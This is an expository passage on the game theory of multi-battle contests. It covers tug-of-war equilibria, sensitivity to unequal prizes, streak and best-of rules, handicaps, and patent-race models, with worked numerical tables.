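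The right rule can also depend on whether the analyst is modeling a battle or the whole contest. In Häfner's model every battle follows the all-pay rule, but if a team wins each battle with probability p, its chance of winning the contest from a tie is

pᴺ/[pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ]

This is Tullock's function with an exponent equal to the margin. A team that wins 60% of battles wins 77% of contests at margin 3. Someone who sees only the final results of many such contests could describe them well with Tullock's function, even though the higher effective effort won every battle.

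## Slightly unequal players and the possibility of several equilibria

The worked example gives both players a prize of 1. If B's prize is 1.0001 instead, A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 49.998% when a single battle decides the contest, to 33% with a required lead of 3, and to almost zero with a required lead of 6. Equal prizes are also a problem, because the contest appears to have several equilibria when the required lead is 3 or more, and in most of them one player fights harder than the other at a tie.

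In *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, the mathematician Alan Hammond investigates both effects, mainly on a line that has no ends.

### Two lists of values

Without symmetry, each player needs a separate list of values. Let V_A(i) and V_B(i) be the two players' values when A's lead is i, and let x and y be the efforts of A and B at that lead. Under the lottery rule with linear costs, an equilibrium in which effort depends only on the lead has to satisfy

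- V_A(i) = [x·V_A(i + 1) + y·V_A(i − 1)]/(x + y) − x
- V_B(i) = [x·V_B(i + 1) + y·V_B(i − 1)]/(x + y) − y
- y·[V_A(i + 1) − V_A(i − 1)] = (x + y)²
- x·[V_B(i − 1) − V_B(i + 1)] = (x + y)²

The first two equations give the players' values, and the last two are the conditions for the best efforts in a single battle.

Let r be A's stake divided by B's at one lead, and s the same ratio at the next. The link from the symmetric solution, s²/(s + 2) = r(1 + 2r), still holds, because its derivation didn't assume symmetry. We used symmetry only to set the ratio at a tie to 1. Without it, we can start from any positive ratio there and work outwards in both directions, which fixes the relative sizes of all the gaps between neighboring values. Each player's gaps add up to that player's prize, so these relative sizes determine the ratio of the prizes. To solve a contest with given prizes, we have to find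 the starting ratios that give the required prize ratio.

### A line without ends

Hammond's game has no required lead. A wins if A's lead grows without limit, and B wins if it falls without limit. If neither happens, each player gets no more than the loser's payoff. Hammond proves that every positive solution of the four equations is an equilibrium, and that there are infinitely many of them when the prizes are equal. This holds even though there seems to be no reason to fight at any particular position, since every position has the same endless line on both sides.

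In one family of solutions, the stake ratios are the same as in the symmetric solution, but the even position, where the ratio is 1, can be anywhere. The ratio is 4.37 one step to either side of it, 44.5 two steps away, and so on. In a second family, the even point lies between two positions. At each of these, the player with the advantage has twice the opponent's stake and exerts an effort of 0.192 against 0.096. One step further out, the stake ratio is 11.7.

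Hammond uses "battlefield" for the place where both players spend heavily. Effort falls sharply on either side of it, and the follower's effort falls faster than the leader's. With probability 1, one player eventually wins every remaining battle. The players fight at the battlefield only because each expects the other to, and the same expectations could equally support a battlefield anywhere else on the line.

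Equilibria exist only if the prizes are nearly equal. Their ratio must lie between a number λ and 1/λ, and λ is at most 0.999904. Hammond proves this bound with arithmetic that a patient reader can check by hand. With stake ratios of 0.71 and 2.91 at two neighboring positions, the nine largest gaps add up to 2.09415 for A and 2.09394 for B, so B's prize is 0.999903 times A's. The remaining gaps can change this ratio by less than one part in a million.

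Numerical work suggested that λ is also at least 0.999902. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* reports that two Berkeley undergraduates, Neo Lee and Adam Ousterovitch, have since proved this with computer assistance. The largest tolerable difference between the prizes is therefore just under one part in ten thousand.

Strictly inside this range, there are at least two families of equilibria, each consisting of one pattern of efforts and all its shifted copies. Hammond conjectures that there are exactly two. Outside the range, no equilibrium of this kind exists, but this doesn't mean that the keener player wins without effort. If neither player makes any effort, coin tosses decide every battle and nobody ever wins. The nonexistence result therefore doesn't show how the keener player should play, and results for lines with ends are more informative.

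### Several equilibria when the prizes are equal

When the margin is 3 and both prizes equal 1, the equations have three solutions. One is the symmetric equilibrium from the worked example, and the other two are mirror images of each other.

| | A favored | Symmetric | B favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's effort at a tie | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| B's effort at a tie | 0.136 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| A's value at a tie | 0.310 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
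| B's value at a tie | 0.095 | 0.184 | 0.310 |
| A wins the contest | 63.7% | 50% | 36.3% |
| Total effort, share of the prize | 59.6% | 63.2% | 59.6% |

A's only advantage in the first column is that both players expect A to fight harder, and this expectation is self-fulfilling. A tie is worth more to A than to B, so A exerts 0.060 to get back to a tie when one behind, while B exerts only 0.010 in the same position. A's effort is about twice what a follower exerts in the symmetric equilibrium.

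Hammond conjectures that with equal prizes there is one equilibrium at margins below 3 and 4N − 9 equilibria at any margin N from 3 upwards, which would be three at margin 3, seven at margin 4 and fifteen at margin 6. The conjecture is based on a pattern in computer plots. Harris and Vickers provide some independent support, having found in simulations of their own model that certain cost functions give about two equilibria for each position on the line. For finite lines, Hammond proves that swapping the players' roles turns each equilibrium into a mirror image with the prize ratio inverted, so asymmetric equilibria come in pairs when the prizes are equal.

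The players also have to agree on which equilibrium they are in. Hammond compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. At margin 3, each player expects to lose 0.18 if both are tough and use the favored player's efforts, and to gain 0.25 if both give way and use the unfavored player's efforts. A player who believes the opponent will be tough should give way, for an expected gain of 0.095, and one who believes the opponent will give way should be tough, for an expected gain of 0.31. On the endless line, two tough players keep pulling the lead back to the middle, and their costs grow without limit.

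None of this helps predict what two particular people would do. Hammond thinks it "fanciful" to expect players of the longer games to settle into one of these equilibria, even after many repetitions. The symmetric equilibrium is the only one that treats the players alike, which makes it a natural choice for strangers, but only while their prizes are almost exactly equal.

### How one part in ten thousand decides a contest

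Now let B's prize be 1.0001 and A's 1. From margin 3 upwards, this difference is just large enough to leave a single equilibrium.

| Required lead | A wins the contest from a tie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.998% |
| 2 | 49.96% |
| 3 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 0.0000005% |

A small edge adds up over many battles, but this effect is far too weak to be the explanation. If B exerted 0.01% more effort than A in every battle, B would win a margin-6 contest 50.015% of the time. The margin would have to be about 11,000 for B to win three contests in four.

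A's retreat reinforces itself. If A expects to lose slightly more often from a tie, a tie is worth less to A, so A fights less to get back to one after falling behind. B can then protect a lead with less effort, which makes taking the lead more valuable to B and a tie even less valuable to A. Each adjustment is small but prompts another, and the process stops only where A is so close to winning the prize that resisting is worthwhile again.

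The gaps between values determine where the battlefield stops. B's gaps must add up to 1.0001 times A's, but on the endless line the ratio in equilibrium is at most about 1.000097. A finite line can make up the difference only by cutting off some of A's gaps, so the battlefield has to lie near the end where A wins. At margin 6, it lies between leads of 3 and 4 for A. The line ends before the gap between leads of 6 and 7, which would have been worth 0.018% of A's prize, and removing that gap is enough to make up the difference.

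The same lead is then much safer for B than for A. At margin 6, when A is three ahead, A wins the next battle only 38% of the time and the contest 33% of the time. A becomes the favorite only when four ahead, with an 80% chance of winning the contest. B has practically won at a tie, and the players' total effort from there is almost zero, compared with 63% of the prize in the symmetric equilibrium.

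Hammond describes the same margin-6 example and expects longer lines to behave similarly, with the weaker player confined to a few positions near one end.

The effect of somewhat larger differences between the players can be expressed as a number of battles. With a required lead of 3, a prize worth 1.25% more to B moves the even position from a tie to a lead of 1 for A. A therefore starts the contest as if one battle behind and wins it 9.5% of the time. Few real rivals value a prize within 1% of each other, so with linear costs the symmetric solution is a poor guide to most contests with a required lead of 3 or more. It is a much better guide when the required lead is 2.

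#### Quadratic costs and short contests

Short contests are much less sensitive to a difference in prizes when the marginal cost of effort rises with effort. With quadratic costs and margin 3, a prize 5.6% larger gives B a 56% chance of winning from a tie. The follower gives up less readily, and the values still change noticeably near both ends of the line, so a small shift of the battlefield can offset a difference in prizes.

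The protection weakens as the line gets longer. At margin 10, a prize only 1.8% larger moves the even position to a lead of 6 for A, and A's chance of winning from a tie falls below 0.01%. The sensitivity therefore also occurs with nonlinear costs, but only in longer contests.

### Do the uniqueness results conflict?

The theorems of Ewerhart and Teichgräber and of Deng and colleagues establish uniqueness only among symmetric equilibria. They are consistent with Hammond's multiple equilibria, because only one of the three at margin 3 is symmetric.

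For quadratic costs, the published uniqueness result of Karagözoğlu and colleagues also covers only symmetric equilibria. In their working paper, they claimed uniqueness without that restriction, but their derivation doesn't justify the broader claim.

The broader claim is probably false for large margins. Quadratic costs act like a Tullock exponent of 1/2, and *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* shows that infinitely many equilibria exist on the endless line for every exponent up to 1. Nobody has counted the equilibria on finite lines for an exponent of 1/2. But the calculations for the endless line suggest that equilibria can exist with very slightly unequal prizes at this exponent too, and this slack allows asymmetric equilibria with equal prizes on a long finite line. They would appear at larger margins than under linear costs, because the ends of the line have more influence.

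Under the all-pay rule, Konrad and Kovenock's equilibrium is unique even for unequal players, because discounting fixes where the tipping states are. Hammond's players don't discount, and far from the ends nothing similar fixes where the battlefield is.

### Continuous time

Economists had allowed for unequal players before Hammond, in versions where the lead moves continuously instead of in steps. In *Racing Under Uncertainty*, Cao (2010) recast the model of *Racing with Uncertainty* with a continuous lead and treated it as a boundary value problem. The players' values are known at the two ends of the line, and differential equations describe how they change in between. An equilibrium is a pair of value functions that satisfies the equations and matches the known values at both ends. Steps 3 and 4 of the symmetric solution use much the same method for a line with separate positions.

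The abstract of the 2010 working paper claims that an equilibrium exists and is unique, with closed-form solutions in some cases. The abstract of the published version, *Racing under uncertainty* (Cao, 2014), mentions only existence. It adds a new definition of the pivot, where competition is most intense, and extends the discouragement effect to a wider class of cost functions. The omission of uniqueness doesn't prove that Cao's model has several equilibria, but the 2010 abstract alone is weak evidence that it has only one.

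*From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* goes further towards explicit answers by removing the ends of the line. The lead drifts towards the player who spends more, while random noise pushes it both ways. If A and B spend at rates a and b, the drift under the lottery rule is (a − b)/(a + b), which never exceeds 1 in either direction.

For this game Hammond reduces the equilibrium to a differential equation that can be solved by direct integration. Let u be A's distance from the battlefield and r the ratio of A's spending to B's. Under the lottery rule,

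r − 1/r + 2 ln r = 8u

At the battlefield, where u is 0, the players spend equally. A spends twice as much as B at a distance of 0.36 and ten times as much at 1.81. Far from the battlefield, the ratio is close to 8u. For any other exponent up to 1, the same formula holds if r is the spending ratio raised to that exponent and the 8 is multiplied by the square of the exponent.

The battlefield can again lie anywhere, so there are infinitely many equilibria. But in continuous time they exist only if the prizes are exactly equal, not merely within one part in ten thousand of each other.

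Hammond connects the two games by letting coin tosses decide some of the battles on the endless line. As the share of battles that depend on effort goes to zero, so does the largest tolerable difference between the prizes, though not steadily. In numerical calculations with the lottery rule, this difference is 0.00968% when every battle depends on effort, rises slightly to 0.00992% when 97.6% do, and falls to about 0.001% at 65%.

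The Tullock exponent has an even stranger effect. With no coin tosses, the tolerable difference seems to fall to zero at an exponent of about 0.9646, then become positive again at slightly lower exponents. Hammond has found at least nine exponents where this happens and has no explanation for them. The idea that the keener player discourages the other implies that the tolerable difference should be small, but doesn't explain why it is one part in ten thousand for the lottery rule and zero for an almost identical rule.

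## How the victory rule changes effort and the security of a lead

In a tug-of-war with equal players, the lottery rule and linear costs, total effort stops rising at 63.2% of the prize, and the winner of the first battle wins the contest about nine times in ten. Changing only the victory rule, while keeping the players and battles of the worked example, can bring total effort close to the whole prize and make a lead worth very little.

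### Three contests that two wins can end

A player who wins the first two battles takes the prize in a tug-of-war with margin 2, in a best of three, and in a contest won by the first player to win two battles in a row. The rules differ only in what happens when the loser of the first battle wins the second. At margin 2, the players are tied and start again. In a best of three, they fight one deciding battle. Under the two-in-a-row rule, the player who was behind now leads and needs one more win.

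A best-of-three contest can be solved backwards from the deciding battle, which is worth 1/4 to each player. In the second battle, the leader's stake is 3/4 and the follower's is 1/4, so the leader wins it with probability 3/4. The expected gains from the one-battle solution give values of 43/64 for the leader and 1/64 for the follower, so each player's stake in the first battle is 42/64. Each player's value at the start is 23/128, and total effort is 41/64, or 64.1% of the prize.

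The two-in-a-row contest can go on for ever, so its values have to be found by solving equations. Let w be the value of having won the last battle and u the value of having lost it. The last battle's winner has a stake of 1 − u, because losing the next one would put them in the opponent's position, and the opponent has a stake of w. The solution is w = 9/19 and u = 1/19. The stakes are then 18/19 and 9/19, a ratio of 2, and each player's value at the start is 3/19. Total effort is 13/19, or 68.4% of the prize.

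| | Margin 2 | Best of three | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's effort in the first battle | 0.180 | 0.164 | 0.105 |
| Follower's value after winning the second battle | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.474 |
| Stake ratio in the second battle | 4.37 | 3 | 2 |
| Winner of the first battle wins the second | 81.4% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Winner of the first battle wins the contest | 90.7% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
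| Expected battles | 2.46 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Total effort, share of the prize | 62.8% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

Most of the differences in the table come from what the follower gains by winning the second battle. Under the two-in-a-row rule that win gives the follower the lead, while at margin 2 it only ties the contest, and tied players spend most of the tie's value on effort. The follower therefore fights harder under the two-in-a-row rule, and the leader has to respond. Players spend less on the first battle under this rule because a lead is worth less, but their later effort more than offsets this. Once somebody has won a battle, their joint effort per battle is 0.316, about twice the 0.152 they spend at margin 2 when one player is ahead.

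Some of the difference in safety comes from the rules themselves rather than from effort. If coin flips decided every battle, the winner of the first battle would win the contest 75% of the time at margin 2 and in a best of three, but 67% of the time under the two-in-a-row rule.

A tennis game at deuce is a margin-2 contest. Deng and colleagues compare it to a contest that requires two wins in a row, but modeling it that way would raise the follower's chance of winning from 9.3% to 25%.

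### Exchangeability

A contest is exchangeable if reordering the past results leaves the players with the same contest still to play, or with the same winner. Ewerhart and Teichgräber introduced this property. The tug-of-war is exchangeable because only the lead matters. At margin 3, for example, A is one ahead after both AAB and ABA. Any best-of series is exchangeable too. A contest won by the first player to win three in a row is not, because B has a streak of one after AAB, while A has a streak of one after ABA.

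Deng and colleagues use exchangeability to explain why an early win keeps its effect. Take any list of results, h. A's stake in the next battle is the value of h followed by a win, minus the value of h followed by a loss. In an exchangeable contest, moving the last result to the front changes nothing. The stake therefore also equals the value of winning the first battle and then seeing h, minus the value of losing it and then seeing h. An old win is worth as much as a new one, however many battles have passed. When the prize instead depends on a streak, results from before the current streak have no value.

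This identity doesn't by itself limit total effort, because both players' stakes could shrink together. Proposition 3 does limit it for sequences of contests that start with a single battle and get longer one step at a time. Each new contest is exchangeable and treats the players alike, it becomes the previous contest if they split the first two battles, and a set number of straight wins from the start is enough to win it. If the players' starting value converges along the sequence, it converges to at least a fixed positive share of the prize, which the players never spend and which depends only on the success function.

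Best-of series form such a sequence. In the worked example, total effort is 50% in a single battle, 64.1% in a best of three, 63.8% in a best of five and 63.1% in a best of seven. In a second sequence, which approaches the tug-of-war, a player wins by taking a lead of two, but one deciding battle settles the contest if the players are still level after a given number of battles. If the deciding battle comes after two battles, the contest is a best of three and total effort is 64.1%. Total effort is 62.5% if it comes after four battles and 62.8% if it comes after six, which is already close to the total in the margin-2 contest with no cutoff.

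The proof extends the argument behind the tug-of-war's ceiling. As a player keeps winning, the value of their position rises from the starting value to the whole prize, and the gaps between successive values add up to the total rise. While the two players' stakes are of similar size, each gap in the leader's value is at most a fixed multiple of a matching gap in the follower's, and the follower's gaps can't add up to more than the starting values. Once the leader's stake is much larger than the follower's, the leader's gaps shrink geometrically. If the starting values were close to zero, the leader's gaps could not add up to the prize.

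### Winning several battles in a row

When K straight wins are needed, a single loss costs the leader the whole streak and gives the opponent a streak of one. The stake ratio still rises with every win, but slowly. If it is r after one win and s after the next, then under the lottery rule

s²/(s + 2) = r

In the tug-of-war, the right-hand side was r(1 + 2r). Without the factor 1 + 2r, the ratio rises from 1 to 2, 3.24, 4.63 and 6.14, and each further win adds a little less than 2. In the tug-of-war, the ratio is already about 4,011 at a lead of three.

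| Wins in a row needed | Total effort | Winner of the first battle wins the contest | Expected battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.4% | 75.0% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 67.1% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 87.3% | 61.0% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 94.3% | 56.5% | 18.7 |

Deng and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that total effort approaches the whole prize as K grows. Just before victory, the leader's stake is 1 − V(−1) and the follower's is V(1), since the follower would gain a streak of one by winning. The ratio of the leader's stake to the follower's grows without limit as K does. The leader's stake can't exceed 1, so V(1) must shrink towards zero. A tie is worth less than a streak of one, so the players' combined payoff after subtracting effort also shrinks towards zero.

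Their Proposition 5 adds that a streak of any fixed length leaves the contest close to even when K is large enough, though the contest approaches even slowly as K grows. With ten straight wins needed, a player who has won three in a row wins the contest 69% of the time, and one who has won nine in a row wins it 96% of the time.

### When players spend nearly the whole prize

What these contests have in common with others that use up nearly the whole prize is that both players are likely to find themselves in a hopeless position before the contest ends. Deng and colleagues call this transient dominance. For a small number ε, it requires that

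- each player has a set of positions, short of the end, in which the rest of the contest is worth at most a share ε of the prize to that player
- with probability at least 1 − ε, play passes through a position from A's set and a position from B's set

By Theorem 4, total effort is then more than 1 − 4ε of the prize, because each player's starting value is at most 2ε. A player can expect to gain at most ε from contests that never reach their hopeless set, because these are rare, and at most another ε from those that do.

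Conversely, total effort above 1 − ε implies transient dominance. This half of the theorem has little bearing on comebacks, because if the players keep less than ε between them, the starting position is hopeless for both, and play always passes through it. A position is hopeless for a player when its value to them is low, whatever their chance of winning. At the start of a ten-in-a-row contest, for example, each player has an even chance of winning, but the contest is worth only 0.029 to each.

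The tug-of-war fails the test because the lead rarely changes hands. At margin 3, being one behind is worth only 0.0064 to a player, so that position is nearly hopeless. But both players are behind at some point in only 10.5% of contests.

#### Random resets

One remedy is to return the score to a tie, with a fixed probability, after each battle that doesn't settle the contest. Theorem 5 shows that, for any reset probability between 0 and 1, the contest has transient dominance once the required lead is large enough. A leader who still needs many more wins has practically beaten the opponent, but the score could reset after any of those wins except the last.

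In the worked example, the increase in total effort from resets grows slowly with the required margin. With a reset chance of one in ten, total effort is 65.2% at margin 3 and 74.9% at margin 10, compared with 63.2% at both margins without resets. At margin 2, resets don't change total effort. They shrink the gain from winning the first battle and the loss from losing it in the same proportion, so V(0) stays at 0.186 and the players spread the same total effort over more battles.

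#### Repeated fights over incumbency

The iterated incumbency contest of Deng and colleagues runs for a set number of rounds. A coin toss picks the first incumbent. In each round, with some probability, a shock forces the incumbent to defend the position in a short contest that favors them. The incumbent after the last round gets the prize. In one version, the incumbent keeps the position by winning a single battle, while the challenger must win K battles first to take it.

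Let V₊ and V₋ be the incumbent's and the challenger's values in one such defense if it were fought for a prize of 1. Both players have the same amount riding on incumbency, namely the difference between holding it and not holding it. Going back one round from the end, the chance of a fight lowers the incumbent's value in proportion to 1 − V₊ and raises the challenger's in proportion to V₋. Going back further, the two values keep moving towards each other at the same relative speed, R = (1 − V₊)/V₋. They start at 1 and 0, so they meet at 1/(1 + R), and total effort approaches

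(R − 1)/(R + 1)

With K = 2, a defense is the same as the second battle of a best of three with the incumbent leading 1–0. V₊ is 43/64 and V₋ is 1/64, so R is 21 and total effort approaches 90.9%. With K = 3, R is about 903 and total effort approaches 99.8%.

A larger advantage for the incumbent raises the limit but slows the approach to it, because fewer challenges succeed. The challenger wins one defense in eight when K is 2 and one in 176 when K is 3. If a shock occurs in every round, total effort after ten rounds is 89.6% with K = 2 and 25.6% with K = 3, and reaching 95% with K = 3 takes about a hundred rounds. The theorem covers only the limit, not this trade-off.

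Deng and colleagues suggest that the model fits markets in which new technology reopens a settled competition, and cite Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as leaders that lost their position. They also apply it to parasites that mutate around a host's immune defenses. These examples illustrate the mechanism but don't provide estimates of how often the shocks come or how large an incumbent's advantage is. Judging by the numbers above, both appear to matter a great deal.

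### Handicapping the leader

A designer who wants to keep the victory rule can change the battles. Smith and Moscarini conjectured, but didn't prove, that the best scoring rule for a contest with a required lead penalizes the leader. In *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, Barbieri and Serena (2022) prove a similar result for a best of three under the lottery rule. In their model, the designer can multiply one player's effort by any factor before the shares are calculated, and the factor can depend on earlier results.

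The best choice multiplies the trailing player's effort by 3 in the second battle and leaves the first and third battles unchanged. The trailing player has a third of the leader's stake and exerts a third of the leader's effort, so the factor makes the second battle even. Total effort rises from 64.1% to 68.8% (11/16). The first battle's winner now wins the contest 75% of the time, the same as if a coin flip decided each battle.

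This contradicts an older result in the theory of tournaments. The economist Margaret Meyer found in 1992 that giving the winner of the first period a small advantage in the second increases effort. The advantage strengthens the incentive to win early and barely reduces effort later. Barbieri and Serena find both effects in a best of three too. But Meyer's contest always lasts two periods, while a best of three ends early if the leader wins again. Helping the leader makes the deciding battle less likely, and the effort lost there outweighs the gain at the start. Giving the follower more than an even chance also lowers total effort, because it reduces effort in the first battle too much.

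Applying the same handicap to a tug-of-war has a much larger effect. If the designer makes every battle even, both players' gain share is 1/4 at every lead, and V(0) is 1/(1 + 3ᴺ), the formula that is wrong under the plain lottery rule. Total effort is 80% at margin 2 and 92.9% at margin 3, and it approaches 100% as the margin grows. The ceiling on total effort therefore holds only when the battles are unbiased. Making them even takes a severe handicap, with the follower's effort counting 9 times as much as the leader's at a lead of one and 81 times at a lead of two.

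Many designers can't adjust the battles to the score. A league, for example, may have to fix in advance who plays at home. For this case, Barbieri and Serena find that in a best of three between equal players, favoring one player in the first battle and the opponent in the second is better than treating them alike in every battle. The player favored first will probably be ahead, so the second advantage will probably help whoever is behind. With a factor of about 4.2 in each direction and an unbiased decider, the chance of a deciding battle rises from 25% to 41%, and total effort rises to 65.5%. The best fixed factors, found numerically, also tilt the decider and bring total effort to 65.8%. They give one player a 48.8% chance of winning, but a coin toss for the roles can make the contest fair.

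Fixed biases stop being useful when the Tullock exponent, which measures how much effort matters in a battle, falls below about 0.8, because a lead then discourages the follower less. A handicap that responds to the score is still optimal at every exponent between 0 and 1, but it gets smaller as the exponent falls. At an exponent of 1/2, a factor of 1.29, applied after raising effort to that power, is enough to make the second battle even.

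Other models lead to related advice. In *Beating the Matthew Effect* (2018), Clark and Nilssen study two all-pay battles in which one player has a head start and winning the first battle brings an advantage in the second. If the player who starts behind can overturn the head start by winning the first battle, expected effort may equal the whole prize. If the head start is very large, the organizer does better to put the whole prize on the first battle. *To Fight or to Give Up?* models a contest won by the player with the higher score at a deadline. Effort is high when the players are level and collapses soon after one goes ahead. The paper proposes splitting the contest into parts and giving head starts when the players are unequal.

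### Battles fought at the same time

If the players fight all the battles at once, nobody can be discouraged by a lead, but the division of the prize can still depend on a required margin. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) consider two players who choose their efforts in n battles simultaneously. The organizer can divide the prize in any way that depends on how many battles each player wins, as long as an extra win never reduces a player's share.

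A prize increase between three and four wins, for example, gives a player a reason to fight a particular battle only if they win exactly three of the others. To maximize effort, the organizer should therefore put the increases where a single battle is most likely to decide whether a player gets them. When the players are equal and n is odd, this is at the middle, and plain majority is the only optimal rule. When one player is much stronger, close results become unlikely. The best rule that treats both players alike may then give the whole prize only to a player who wins by a large enough margin and otherwise split it equally. Under that rule, the weaker player can fight for half the prize by trying to avoid a decisive defeat, while the stronger player has to win decisively to get all of it.

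The organizer should require a clean sweep only if the players are very unequal. With three battles and a Tullock exponent of 1/2, the weaker player's costs must be at least 14 times the stronger player's. Below that ratio, a simple majority rule is better. If the organizer may treat the players differently, the best rule gives the weaker player a head start of zero or more wins and awards the whole prize to the player with the higher total.

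These results require effort to have a limited influence on each battle. The theorem for rules that treat the players alike covers exponents up to 1 for two battles, 1/2 for three or four, and 1/4 for seven or eight. When effort has more influence, the simple equilibrium can fail because a player may prefer to withdraw from every battle. The theorem covers the worked example's exponent of 1 only for one or two battles. With two, the rule gives the prize to a player who wins both and splits it if each wins one, and equal players spend 50% of the prize. If they instead fought the battles in turn and continued after a tie, as at margin 2, they would spend 62.8%.

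At exponent 1/2, equal players spend 37.5% of the prize on three simultaneous battles decided by majority and 36.5% on a sequential best of three. Only the timing differs, so hiding the score raises spending by just one percentage point at this exponent, because a lead causes little discouragement when battles are this noisy. Players spend more in a margin-2 contest, 42.4% of the prize.

### Which rule for which aim

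An organizer who wants the highest total effort from equal players should make leads easy to lose. Under the lottery rule, a long required streak or a handicapped tug-of-war brings total effort close to the value of the prize, while a longer plain tug-of-war or best-of series does not. If the organizer can run only two or three battles on average, requiring two wins in a row works about as well as a handicapped best of three. The streak rule is easier to run because the organizer doesn't have to measure effort or adjust the battles.

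Mostly the same rules are best for suspense, measured by how often the winner of the first battle goes on to lose the contest. This happens 9.3% of the time when victory requires a lead of two, 12.5% in a best of three, 25% when it requires two wins in a row and 43.5% when it requires ten in a row. However, a contest requiring ten in a row lasts 18.7 battles on average, and the players spend only about 5% of the prize in each battle, compared with 50% in a single-battle contest. A shorter required streak would be better for spectators who want hard-fought battles as well as an open result.

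Where the serve affects each point, an organizer can also use it as a mild handicap. *Catch-Up* (2018) analyzes a rule that gives the serve to the player who lost the last point, whereas many sports give it to the player who won it. With no required lead, the two rules give each player the same chance of winning the game. Requiring a two-point lead makes the game longer, especially under the catch-up rule, but has little effect on who wins. The analysis assumes fixed chances of winning a point on serve, so it leaves out any change in effort.

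If effort is wasteful, as in lobbying or litigation, the ranking reverses. Under the lottery rule, equal players keep half the prize in a single battle, 37% at margin 2 and less than 6% when ten straight wins are needed. A single battle is therefore the best of these rules, and any rule that gives the loser another chance wastes more effort. Under the all-pay rule, a tug-of-war can waste less effort than a single battle, but only if the players are unequal enough for one of them to give up without a fight.

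## Momentum in the race models that followed Harris and Vickers

Under the same victory rule, a small lead can be decisive in one model and almost irrelevant in another, depending on the model's assumptions about luck, costs and prizes. These assumptions affect momentum, which is how much winning one battle raises a player's chance of winning the next. Strategic momentum comes only from a change in the players' stakes, unlike psychological momentum, which comes from confidence or mood. All the momentum in the worked example is strategic, because the players are equally able and would each win half the battles if their stakes were equal.

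A short calculation shows which player the stakes favor. Subtracting the follower's stake from the leader's and regrouping the terms gives

leader's stake − follower's stake = combined value if the leader wins − combined value if the follower wins

With a required lead of 2, if the player who is one ahead wins again, the contest ends and the players' combined payoff is 1. If the follower wins, they return to a tie, where their expected combined payoff is only 0.372 because they will spend the rest on effort. The difference of 0.628 equals the gap between the leader's stake of 0.814 and the follower's stake of 0.186. The leader has momentum because a win by the follower leads to more heavy effort from both players.

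This calculation covers only stakes, but a win can also make a player stronger. In *Keep On Fighting*, Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014) study all-pay battles in which success brings a later advantage over the rival, which could represent confidence, experience or better equipment. They find that the laggard's expected effort is still higher than the rival's at some stage, so comparing efforts isn't enough to show who has momentum.

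### Patent races that a small lead can end

In some early models of patent races, past research had no effect on a firm's present chance of discovery, so no firm could get ahead. In others, progress was certain, and a firm with the slightest lead could scare off its rival and then work at a monopolist's pace. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), call this second outcome ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small head start.

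Their first model shows that ε-preemption can happen even when discovery depends partly on luck. Two firms pay a fixed cost per month of research, and a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent. One firm alone would make a profit, but both would expect a loss if neither dropped out before the discovery. One firm starts slightly earlier, and neither can speed up.

If both stay in, the early firm is the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from continuing even against a rival. The late firm would still expect a loss then, so it would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the late firm drops out at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the early firm's.

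A follower competes only if it has a chance of taking the lead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen when the research has two stages, because a firm that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish it first. The other firm may then drop out.

A firm can also leapfrog its rival if it can make progress before the rival notices. In another of their models, each firm needs a set number of steps to finish and can take zero, one or two per period, but sees the other's choice only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one with more steps gets the patent, and a coin toss breaks a tie.

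Suppose the patent is worth 1, one step costs 0.05 and two steps cost 0.20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took one step, the follower could draw level by taking two and expect a profit of 0.30. If the follower always did this, the leader would take two steps and win for certain. Both firms therefore randomize. The follower takes two steps 30% of the time, the leader takes one step 40% of the time, and the leader gets the patent 94% of the time.

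A follower two or more steps behind drops out, because it would still be behind even after a successful double step. As the periods get shorter, the follower has less time to act unseen. In the limit, a firm gives up if it is behind at all.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for firms that take turns and can choose any amount of effort. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise the rival makes a difference only in the first stage. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go. A small lead is decisive in these races because a leader who keeps working can't fall behind.

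### What uncertainty changed

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers observed that most earlier models contained either uncertain research or rivals who respond to each other's progress, but not both. They combined the two by making every battle a small patent race with an uncertain outcome.

*On the Trail of Lost Pennies* traces the battle rule to a 1980 model by Lee and Wilde. Firms A and B choose effort rates x and y. Each firm's time to a breakthrough follows an exponential distribution, with mean 1/x for A and 1/y for B. The first firm to make a breakthrough wins the battle, so A wins with probability x/(x + y), as under the lottery rule.

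The costs are different, though, because a firm pays for as long as the battle lasts, which is 1/(x + y) on average. If A's effort rate x costs c(x) per unit of time, A expects to pay c(x)/(x + y). When B works harder, A is less likely to win, but the battle ends sooner and costs A less.

Harris and Vickers proved that an equilibrium exists for a fairly general class of cost functions. If the players are equal, a symmetric equilibrium exists, and it is the only symmetric one if cost is effort raised to a power greater than 1. On a short line, weaker conditions on costs are enough. In their tug-of-war, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

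The solution is especially simple when costs are quadratic, with c(x) = x². If A's stake is D, A's expected payoff from the battle, relative to losing without effort, is (Dx − x²)/(x + y). A's best effort rate satisfies Dy = x² + 2xy. Winning the battle therefore raises A's value by 2x, and losing lowers it by x²/y.

Calculating each gap between neighboring values in two ways, as in the lottery solution, gives two rules:

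- after another win, the leader's effort equals the follower's effort before that win
- the ratio of the leader's effort to the follower's doubles with each win

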